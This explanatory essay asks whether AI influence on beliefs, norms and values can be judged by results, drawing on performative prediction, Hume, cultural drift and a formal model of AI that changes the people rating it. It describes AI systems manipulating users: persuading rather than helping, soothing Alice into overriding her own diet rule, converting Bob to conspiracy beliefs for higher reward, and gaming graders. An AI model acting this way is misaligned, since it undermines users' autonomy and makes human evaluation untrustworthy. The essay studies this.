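# Can AI's influence on culture, norms and public belief be checked by its results?

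## What outcome feedback is and why some domains lack it

Outcome feedback means learning whether an action or judgment was good by observing its results. Engineers and weather forecasters improve this way. So do companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), whose training methods try many variations of a model's behaviour and keep whatever scores well. This works well only if the score accurately reflects how good the behaviour is. If an AI system designs a bridge, people can check whether the bridge stands. But AI systems also answer questions about politics, morals, art and how to live, and some of those answers change what people believe or value before those same people judge whether the answers were good.

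Outcome feedback works for car safety. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on testing AI systems, describes roughly how. Companies crash test cars and learn most of what a real crash would do. Drivers try the cars in places with little traffic, where a steering fault will probably show up. The faults that slip through usually lead to a handful of accidents and a recall. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, quoted in the teaching blog post *Is teaching a wicked game*, gives the example of a meteorologist, who soon gets accurate information about how her forecasts turned out, whereas an emergency-room physician mostly does not.

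A weather forecast has a result, since it either rains or it doesn't. The feedback delay, meaning the time between an action and the evidence that shows whether it went well, is about a day. The forecaster also has an independent standard, which is a standard of success that the system being judged cannot change. Her forecast affects neither the weather nor the rain gauge's reading. Even so, a single outcome teaches her little. Hogarth and colleagues (1991) point out in *Learning from Feedback* that an outcome mixes information about how the task works with information about how well the learner is doing, so she needs many forecasts to tell a bad method from unpredictable weather.

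### One town and three questions

In a hypothetical town, the council wants to build 400 flats beside the railway station. In January, 35% of residents support the plan. Over the spring, many residents discuss it with a chatbot that favours it, and by June support has risen to 60%. Nearly all the residents who came to support the plan tell a pollster they are glad they changed their minds.

The shift question is whether the chatbot changed people's views. The pollster can answer it by comparing residents the chatbot reached with residents it didn't. Without that comparison, the pollster can't rule out that a newspaper campaign caused the rise. The accuracy question is whether the new views are true. Suppose residents now believe that the tallest block will have six storeys, that the local school has room and that rents will fall. Anyone can check the first two beliefs this week, but it will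 take years to find out whether rents fall. Perhaps two of the three turn out to be true.

The value question is whether the change was for the better. The residents' gladness is weak evidence at best that it was, because the chatbot may have led them to care less about quiet streets and more about room for newcomers. In that case they are judging the change by priorities that the change gave them, and by their January priorities it might count as a loss. The town might have been just as content if a chatbot had talked the plan's supporters into opposing it. Regret would have been stronger evidence, because it would mean the plan looked bad even by the new priorities. So the answer to the shift question is yes, the answer on accuracy is mixed, and the value question is still unanswered.

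### Late, hard to measure, or without an independent standard

These problems need different remedies, though people often describe them all as "we can't measure it". The effect of the flats on rents may take ten years to appear, and by then interest rates and migration will have moved rents too, but persuasion can't change what the rents are. The effect on trust between neighbours is hard to measure. There is presumably a fact about it, which surveys measure badly and better surveys might measure less badly. A pollster can ask all the residents tonight whether they were right to trade quiet for newcomers and get a clear reply, but the chatbot has already influenced the people replying, and neither waiting nor a better questionnaire removes that influence.

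*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls an environment "kind" when its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Even prompt, exact feedback can be worthless if acting on a prediction, or making it, helps cause the predicted outcome. The paper gives the example of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and he was invariably right because his hands were carrying it from one patient to the next. In another example, an employer hires people who score high on a test and then gives them special treatment, such as the best mentors, so the test will seem to predict performance very well.

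The economist Oskar Morgenstern made the general argument in 1928 that a forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes, and he concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this causal influence of a prediction on its own target "performativity". If a video site predicts that you will like a clip and so displays it prominently, you become more likely to click on it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and fill it.

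They also set out the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Suppose the outcome y depends on the published prediction ŷ through a function R, so that y = R(ŷ), with both y and ŷ between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = ŷ at some point, where the prediction comes true even after publication. But there can be more than one such point. In the town, for example, a forecast of 30% support might dishearten supporters and produce exactly 30%, while a forecast of 70% might draw in waverers and produce exactly 70%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, similarly concludes that in machine learning, calibrated predictions, whose stated probabilities match what happens, are always achievable but not always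 desirable.

For a predictive model, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error after deployment into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use, θ its replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) the populations that each produces. Risk is average error, and PR, the "performative risk", is the error θ makes on the population it has itself shaped:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is how badly θ predicts people as they currently are, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by θ changing people, and they call reducing it steering. Someone who sees only the total error fall cannot tell whether learning or steering caused it. A model can also reach a point where it looks optimal on the data its own deployment generated, even though a better model exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. *When Predictions Shape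 Reality* (2026), a review of this field, states that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. That seems too strong for a forecast nobody reads, but someone nearly always reads a chatbot's answers.

Conditional forecasts can sometimes solve this problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid example. If the forecaster predicts many cases, policymakers impose distancing and few cases follow; if the forecaster predicts few, they do nothing and many follow. No single forecast can be right, because the policy switches abruptly and so R is not continuous. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the policymakers do. The town's chatbot could likewise forecast rents with the flats and without them, though only one of the two forecasts could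 be checked against a result.

In all of these cases, the prediction changes the outcome but not the standard used to measure it. Doctors can diagnose typhoid in the same way whoever spread it. With the value question, the chatbot has changed the standard itself. Conditional forecasts do not obviously help, because residents who got the flats and residents who didn't would both be judging by priorities the chatbot had shaped.

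### Attitudes as facts

People's minds can still be measured. The philosopher John Searle distinguishes two senses of "objective". A claim is epistemically objective if its truth does not depend on the attitudes of whoever is checking it. The claim that Rembrandt was born in 1606 is objective in this sense, but whether he was a better painter than Rubens is a matter of opinion. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists whatever anyone feels, as mountains do. Pains and thoughts are ontologically subjective because they exist only in someone's experience. In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle argues that we can have objective knowledge of things that are ontologically subjective. For example, a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because people accept it as one, yet anyone who denies that it is one is mistaken.

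"Sixty per cent of residents support the plan" is a claim about attitudes, but it is still true or false. "Residents ought to support the plan" looks more like the comparison of painters. Searle's distinction leaves open whether questions about what people ought to value have right answers, and philosophers have proposed standards from outside any one culture that might supply them. People can disagree about those questions and still find out what people do value, or when that changed.

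*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that cultural work, such as writing a letter or composing a song, does not converge on one solution. An evaluator therefore cannot score it by its closeness to a ground truth, meaning the fact or result against which an answer is scored. The paper calls for evaluation that involves people and considers the cultural context. This seems right, but the lack of a single standard does not mean there is no standard independent of the model. For example, five poets who have never used the model may disagree about its sonnet without it having influenced any of them.

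### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared convincing a voter called Bob to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants.

Trial and error suits the first task well. A system can send a thousand versions of a message to people like Bob, count how many then say they will vote for Alice, keep the best versions and vary them again. Nobody has to know why those versions work. The second task has no such count. Bob votes once, and the effects take years to appear and are mixed with those of many other forces on society. Bob might also say the advice helped even if the system had merely persuaded him. Christiano concludes that people can still learn from data here, but only if they understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Other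 pairs on his list differ in the same way: reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or improving someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life. Goals that are easy to measure already had an advantage, and machine learning widens it by searching through far more strategies than people could try.

A developer could get some outcome feedback by scoring the system on whether Bob knows, after the conversation, how Alice voted on housing and taxes. This trains the system to be accurate about those votes. But the score doesn't measure which facts matter to Bob, and a system can still persuade quite effectively by choosing which true things to mention.

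People disagree about how bad this gets. Carl Shulman, in a reply to Christiano's post, expects that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to undo most manipulation of the kind that comes from maximising clicks. Christiano's median expectation in the same exchange is that people solve the problem of getting AI to do what they intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's reply seems strongest where people can still recognise the manipulation after it has happened, which they might not be able to do in the housing town.

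### Social norms and the Saudi study

A social norm is a rule people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, gives four conditions: enough people know the rule and when it applies, they expect others to follow it, they believe others expect them to follow it, and they prefer to follow it as long as those expectations hold. She brushes her teeth whatever others do, so toothbrushing is not a social norm. But she would not ask for pay based on her education if she expected her co-workers to follow a rule of pay by seniority.

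Whether a norm is good is part of the value question, but the expectations that sustain it are beliefs about other people, which can be false. Bicchieri cites a study from the early 1970s in which every Oregon landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, the economists Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested what happens when someone corrects people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in his session had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, even though the typical participant knew half the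 people there.

The experimenters then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 32% of the men who saw the figures, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Three to five months later, the experimenters reached most of the men by phone and asked about their wives.

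| Wife's job search outside the home | Not shown the figures | Shown the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Interviewed for a job | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Employed | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The differences in applications and interviews are statistically significant, while the difference in employment is not. All three rest on the husbands' word.

The men may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 men. Half of them reported only how many items on a list they agreed with, so they never had to state their view on women working. Some lists included the statement about women working, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without it gave the share who supported it. That share was 80%, against 82% among men who answered directly. A later survey of students at King Saud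 University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family, so the size of the error in Riyadh may not carry over to related topics.

The sign-ups in Riyadh show whether the charts shifted the men's beliefs. They don't show that the new beliefs were accurate, since charts with an inflated figure would presumably have raised sign-ups too. The evidence for accuracy is the anonymous count, which the experimenters took before anyone saw a chart. The order matters because a false figure can change what people privately think if enough of them believe it, and a later count might then match the figure.

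## Arguments over whether a culture can be judged by a standard outside it

The experimenters in Riyadh counted what the men privately thought before showing anyone a chart. Nobody can do the equivalent for a whole culture, because by the time its members ask whether a change in their values was for the better, the change has already reached them. Philosophers worried about this long before AI. The worry, which is usually called circularity, amounts to an argument in five steps:

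1. People judge their culture's values by standards they already hold.
2. They learned most of those standards from the same culture.
3. So when the culture's values change, people's standards tend to change too.
4. So people tend to approve of a change once it has happened, whether or not it was an improvement.
5. If people would approve either way, their approval is no evidence that the change was an improvement.

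Someone who believes in moral truth could accept every step, since the argument is about evidence and leaves open whether some values really are better than others. The conclusion also changes little if people are slightly more likely to approve of improvements than of other changes. Suppose they come to approve of 95% of the changes that were improvements and 90% of those that weren't. Someone who gave a change a 50% chance of being an improvement, and then learned that people approve of it, should raise that estimate only to about 51%.

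The weakest step is probably the second. People don't have to learn from a culture to dislike pain or hunger. They also learn many standards from their culture, and these rarely all change together, so someone whose views on women's work have changed can still judge the results of that change by her unchanged views on cruelty. An outside standard matters most when a change is broad enough to alter those other standards too.

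### Moral progress

Most people now think that abolishing slavery and giving women the vote made the world better, and by their own standards they are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an Enlightenment view that history tends toward freedom. In one version, progress is inevitable, and people have little power to advance or obstruct it. An eighteenth-century European who believed this would naturally have considered his own society among the most advanced.

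The essay *Whither Moral Progress?* describes how morality could appear to have progressed when it hasn't. Someone charts how much past morality differed from today's, sees the difference steadily shrink, and mistakes this for improvement. In a toy model, a society's values move one unit in a random direction each century, so the typical distance between its values n centuries ago and its values today is about √n. Values from nine centuries ago are about three units away, those from four centuries ago about two, and last century's about one. The chart slopes down to zero at the present even though the changes had no overall direction, and people in any other century could have drawn the same chart ending in their own time.

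The essay also considers the reply that people don't think of themselves as the moral peak. Its author is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and can easily imagine a future civilisation that considers them people and condemns ours for failing to cryopreserve those that died in captivity. But imagining better descendants doesn't show that our ancestors were worse than us.

Defenders of moral progress point out that people judge old science by current science too, and few conclude that progress in physics is an illusion. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because physicists can also test their theories by predicting eclipses, whose timing doesn't depend on what physicists have been taught. *Vindicating moral progress* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that anyone who accepts some valid moral standards can make plausible judgments of progress,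 given plausible criteria and good evidence that social changes met them. But those criteria risk being circular. Avoiding this would require a test of values whose result, like the timing of an eclipse, doesn't depend on what people have been taught. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several candidates.

### Hume's test of time

One way to avoid relying on a culture's own standards is to ask people from other cultures. The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed this for art in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He observed that Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, still pleased Paris and London despite changes in climate, government, religion and language. Hume argued that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but that foreigners and later generations will see his faults.

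Hume also described ideal critics, or "true judges", who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. Their joint verdict is his standard of taste. Commentators have accused him of circular reasoning, in which good art is what good critics approve and good critics are those who approve good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, argues that the test of time avoids this problem. Some works please for centuries, and observers can see this without first deciding who the good critics are. They can then draw rough rules about what pleases from those works. A critic proves her delicacy by noticing small instances of what the rules describe.

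Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain the last step. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume means the rules of art to confirm a critic's judgment as the key confirmed the tasters'.

The argument therefore depends on the test of time, which requires audiences that formed their opinions separately. In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson defends the test by arguing that critics in different ages make different errors. Critics follow fashions and favour their friends, and in one prestigious music competition the randomly assigned order of performance affected the results. A consensus that lasts for centuries is unlikely to result from any one of these influences. But Robson adds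 that this holds only if the critics are sufficiently independent. If later critics deferred to earlier ones and copied them, their agreement would add no further evidence.

Lasting praise is much stronger evidence of a poem's quality when each generation judges it independently. Suppose a mediocre poem has a 30% chance of winning over any one generation for reasons unrelated to its quality. If ten generations judge it independently, the chance that it wins over all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the last nine repeat the first generation's verdict, the chance is still 30%. Real critics fall somewhere in between. When the errors of n critics have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average verdict is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent critics. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand critics are about as reliable as ten independent ones.

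Robson thinks critics have been independent enough, because later generations so often drop what earlier ones praised. Hume, for example, thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison as to call a molehill as high as Tenerife, but most modern critics prefer Bunyan. Critics' independence is still open to some doubt, because in experiments people have come to like paintings more just from seeing them repeatedly, and famous paintings are the ones people see most.

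The test can detect work that owed its reputation to a passing fashion. Failing it is weak evidence against a work, as Robson concedes, since works get lost and critics ignored many artists because of their sex, race or class. Windsor notes that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. The test is also very slow, and Robson limits his argument to works whose reputations have lasted well over a century.

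It is much less clear that the test of time works for morals, even though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes Hume's views on art as intimately connected to his moral philosophy. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that had little contact with each other, and many respected thinkers defended it. Those thinkers may have been prejudiced, and few of them consulted the slaves, but rejecting their views for these reasons relies on a judgment about prejudice rather than on the test of time. Hume didn't apply his test to morals either. He found Homer's heroes lacking in humanity and decency, considered this a real blemish in the poems, and thought a man confident of his moral standard was right not to bend it for any writer.

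Widespread use of AI would weaken the test for new works. The admiration for Homer that readers recorded before chatbots existed is still as good as evidence as it was then. But readers in Paris and London may ask the same few models which of this year's novels are worth reading and why, and those models learned what good writing is from earlier critics. That raises ρ, and waiting another century wouldn't lower it.

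### Survival and cultural drift

A community that bans farming and has no other source of food will starve, even if its members approve of the ban. Survival is therefore a result that doesn't depend on approval. Cultural evolution theory generalises this. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, describes the theory's three parts: variation (people do things differently), transmission (they learn from each other) and selection (some practices spread more than others). Groups with ruinous norms shrink or copy their neighbours, and the norms disappear.

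This standard can identify only norms that ruin a group, but norms can be bad in other ways. For example, a norm of enslaving neighbours might help a group survive. A standard that identified only ruinous norms would still be worth having if it worked.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that cultural selection no longer works well. In *Our Big Oops* he compares humanity to a car that stays on the road only if the driver reacts quickly enough for the car's speed and the road's bends. Similarly, a culture stays adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and with the culture's own drift. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease struck them often. When one drifted into bad norms, its neighbours replaced it. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred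 national ones, and then into a single elite world culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in under twenty years, and activists push for large changes that have little to do with survival.

Hanson worries about the parts of culture that people can't easily change alone, including most social norms. He exempts technology and business practice, where anyone can try something different and innovation is at a record pace. The main selection pressure left on the parts he worries about is that some groups have more children than others. Hanson says the Amish and the Haredim, two insular religious groups, have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group that makes up one person in a thousand would need ten doublings, or two centuries, to equal today's world population. That is a very long time to wait for feedback, and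 the result would mostly measure fertility.

The post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection has worked, and that Hanson's stated fears, such as slower innovation and a less liberal world, come from inside the culture he claims to view from outside. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, and that he takes the outside view to show them the threat. This seems reasonable, but in saying it he concedes that survival doesn't settle which culture is better. In *Our Big Oops* he makes the more modest point that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else it cares about.

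Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about a different part of the mechanism. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but the damage they could do was limited, because a community they badly weakened would lose out to others, and the ideology would decline with it. AI systems can now write, pass on and select cultural material. If they came to do most of this, an ideology could keep spreading even as the people living under it became worse off.

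Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B. This shows that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily, but it is weak evidence for the larger claim. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say, people did much of the spreading, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

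They also describe a milder outcome that would be hard to notice. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, but have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position beside a much larger culture made by machines. People might be quite happy with what they had, so asking them would reveal no problem, even though they could no longer steer the culture's direction.

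AI culture still depends on people for now, because companies need customers, but this dependence selects for appeal. Brinkmann and colleagues tentatively conjecture that tuning models on human feedback could spread highly believable myths, and that market demand could multiply appealing apps whose effects on welfare vary. They think AI could also add variety by combining ideas in ways no person would have tried. Whether it restores the variety whose loss Hanson regrets probably depends on how many different systems people use. Hanson expects human-level AI to add selection pressure only if AIs are free to evolve their own cultures independently of human ones. The cultures that won would then presumably be the ones that suited AIs.

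### Moral truth and convergence

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so a whole culture can be wrong. But even if they are right, people would still need some sign that they were getting closer to the truth. The usual candidate is convergence. If people who start with different values learn the relevant facts, reason carefully and end up agreeing, one explanation is that they have found something true. (Rawls, Williams and Elster proposed instead to judge views by how people came to hold them.)

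Moral agreement between cultures is harder to measure than it looks. Hume wrote that writers of all nations praise justice and truthfulness, but he attributed part of this agreement to language, because a word like "virtue" already implies praise. The differences show up in particular cases. Homer admires Ulysses, who often lies for no good reason. In the French writer Fénelon's version, Ulysses's son risks his life rather than lie.

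The evolutionary debunking objection is that even real moral agreement can be explained without any moral truth. Natural selection favoured people who cared for their children, returned favours and punished cheats, because such people left more descendants. It would have done so whether or not cheating is wrong. The philosopher Sharon Street turned this into a dilemma for realists in 2006. If selection had no connection with moral truth, she argued, human values could match that truth only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths, but she considered this a worse scientific explanation than the simple one that certain attitudes helped people reproduce.

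Some realists reply that selection also shaped human eyesight, which people rightly trust. Debunkers answer that seeing a cliff is useful only if the cliff is there, whereas punishing cheats is useful whether or not cheating is wrong. Other realists assume that survival is at least somewhat good, and argue that selection pushed people toward at least one true value by making them value survival. But this reply assumes a moral truth in order to show that people can know moral truths.

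Michael Huemer replies that moral truth best explains why many societies have turned against slavery, torture and conquest in recent centuries, a change that selection doesn't obviously explain. Growing wealth or the influence of a few powerful liberal states could also explain it. This seems the most promising of the replies because historians can investigate it. Huemer's view would gain support if societies with little contact moved the same way for different local reasons, but agreement among societies would be much weaker evidence if most of them moved after pressure from the same few countries.

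AI could create the same problem quickly. If most people consult models trained on similar text and tuned to similar tastes, that common source would explain any agreement that followed, whether or not the shared belief was true. AI might also help people reflect by finding objections they would need years to find alone. But nobody knows how much reflection is enough, so there is no definite time after which convergence would count as feedback.

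### The facts that values rest on

Suppose the parents in a village beat their children because they believe beating makes children honest. Researchers could follow these children and similar children who aren't beaten, and see which group lies more. If beating makes no difference, that finding and the villagers' own wish for honest children give them a reason to stop, without appeal to any value from outside their culture.

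This sort of check applies to much of what people call moral progress. In *Moral progress*, Lumer distinguishes improvements in moral theory, improvements in moral systems and conduct, and what he calls mundane progress, which is improvement of the world by moral criteria of social well-being. Once people accept the criteria, mundane progress can be measured by counting things such as infant deaths and injuries. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture largely determines what people want, but hold that researchers can still study how different cultural patterns affect welfare. That seems right for disease and early death, but less clearly so for satisfaction, which people report by standards their culture gave them.

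The method can't test values that don't depend on the disputed fact. If the villagers prize obedience for its own sake, or think children's pain doesn't matter, the study gives them no reason to change. How long a study takes depends on the fact being tested. A study of injuries might need a year, and one of honesty in adult life might need thirty.

This candidate probably holds up better than the earlier ones under widespread AI influence, because persuasion can't change how many children died last year. It can still affect which deaths people investigate, whether they believe the count, and how much they care about it.

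### Standards inside a practice

Perhaps people can judge their culture without leaving it. The blog essay *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* argues that many practices people call subjective have their own standards, which are stable enough to allow progress and which people can revise for reasons. It compares two arguments for free will. In the first, free will exists because I directly experience myself as the author of my actions. In the second, physical causes may determine every action, but the freedom people care about is acting on their own reasons without compulsion. According to the essay, most readers will probably find the second argument better, even though both reach the same conclusion and philosophers still disagree about free will. The essay explains this disagreement with a point from the philosopher David Chalmers, that any philosophical argument has premises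 a reasonable person could deny. People can still examine those premises one at a time.

The essay says the same of literary canons, the works readers use to place and judge other works. Feminist critics showed systematically how the canon had excluded women and how women's writing had engaged with the male tradition. Syllabuses changed, largely because the critics won the argument, according to the essay.

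This is a serious answer to the circularity argument. If people abandoned an old standard because it failed by its own criteria, or because those living under it objected, then the change had a direction and wasn't just an arbitrary shift in taste. Defenders of moral progress often add that people who have lived under both the old and new rules seldom want to go back.

The direction of a change is evidence only if the process couldn't just as easily have produced the opposite change. A critic who persuades a faculty has to overcome opponents who know the same books and argue about as well. A chatbot that argues much better than its users might be able to talk them out of a standard and back into it a month later, and each time they would feel they had followed the better argument. Internal standards also need people who can apply them without help. If students learn what counts as a good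 argument mostly from a model, they will tend to find the model's arguments good. The essay acknowledges some of this risk. It calls for AI that shows people which norms they are relying on and helps them question those norms, and it treats flattery of a user's existing commitments as a failure to do so.

Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, is more pessimistic and compares morals with chess. Top chess players are better than their predecessors partly because they learn from chess engines, and they are right to trust the engines because anyone can see who wins. Brinkmann and colleagues report something similar for Go. The quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved from 1950 until the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and began inventing others that neither people nor AlphaGo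 had played. The researchers measured quality with a superhuman Go program, which would look circular if wins and losses didn't show how well the program plays.

Moral judgment, unlike a game, has no final score, so Prewitt concludes that we can never be confident that AI is better at it than people are, even if everyone says it is. He argues that asking users begs the question because users make mistakes, and that asking supposedly wise people does so in a different way. He also says that attempts to measure AI's moral and artistic judgment "will never tell us anything worth taking seriously". That is too strong, because a test can show that a model contradicts itself or that its moral advice rests on a false belief about what causes suffering, and both are worth knowing.

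His objection to relying on wise people does apply to an obvious way of making AI better at ethics, which is to train it to write moral arguments that professional philosophers grade highly. This rewards arguments that philosophers find convincing, and some wrong arguments are very convincing. Suppose each grade is the sum of an argument's soundness and some extra persuasiveness unrelated to soundness, and that the two vary independently along bell curves, with persuasiveness having twice the spread. Persuasiveness then has four times the variance, so on average only a fifth of a top-graded argument's lead over the mean grade comes from soundness. Training would still make the arguments somewhat sounder, but it would increase their extra persuasiveness much faster.

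A developer could penalise the model whenever a philosopher approves a provably wrong argument. That might teach it to avoid provable mistakes, but most disputed moral arguments have no proof either way, and the habit might not carry over to them. The graders may also change. Prewitt expects that as models get better at predicting people's moral answers, people will defer to them more, and their answers will drift toward the predictions. The models' scores would then rise steeply even if their judgment had not improved.

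## A formal model of AI that changes the people who evaluate it

Prewitt worried that people's moral answers would drift toward whatever AI models predict, raising the models' scores without any improvement in judgment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this kind of loop in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They assume away most of the practical difficulties by supposing that the AI's designer knows exactly what a person wants at each moment and exactly how each of the AI's actions will change those wants. The designer still has to decide whether the AI should satisfy the person's earlier wants or the later ones.

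### A reward function that can change

The model builds on the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps the agent plans for. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over those H steps. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and where the dirt is, and the reward might be one point for each patch it cleans.

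The reward function in this model never changes. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings usually also fit one fixed reward function to those ratings, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to this method, acknowledges that people's preferences drift constantly. Preferences can shift even while a rater works through a long batch of examples, though the method treats those ratings as independent.

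Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which is everything about the person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the model includes a probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) for each combination of new state and new θ. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

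In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice really would be satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

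A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gets the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, even those at which the person was in a different cognitive state. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, which makes it the natural choice. If no policy is, the process is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to choose whose judgment counts.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

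Bob is either in his original state or a believer in conspiracy theories. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, after which he is a believer, or does nothing, after which he is in his original state. Original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10, while converted Bob rates them at +100 and −100. Original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, and converted Bob would want it always to show them. The case is normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal for both.

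Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences. The influence has changed them by the next step, so each later act scores 100. Over H steps, constant influence therefore totals −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone totals 10H.

| Steps planned for | Bob left alone | Bob influenced at every step |
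|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influence scores higher than the other action from three steps onward, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. Mixing the two actions never scores above the higher figure in each row. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob against his wishes, and he will be pleased afterwards.

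The totals are very different if the same version of Bob judges every step. Over four steps, original Bob scores constant influence at −400 and being left alone at +40, while converted Bob scores constant influence at +400 and being left alone at −400. The residents in the housing town were in much the same position, since they endorsed the change under their June priorities but might not have under their January ones.

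### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives by testing them on several small examples. Each objective is a different rule for turning these conflicting scores into a single quantity to maximise. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

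| Objective | Who scores each step | Converts original Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Yes, from three steps | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | No | Yes |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the AI | No | Yes |
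| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, if the AI changes nothing about them | No | No |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each with a veto | No | No |

Real-time reward is the rule that converted Bob. It maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

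where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this rule, because every click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The rule can even overrule a unanimous person. Suppose someone's original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to influence, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer being left alone by the same 5 points. Over three steps, leaving the person alone totals 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The rule favours influence because the changed self gives higher scores to everything.

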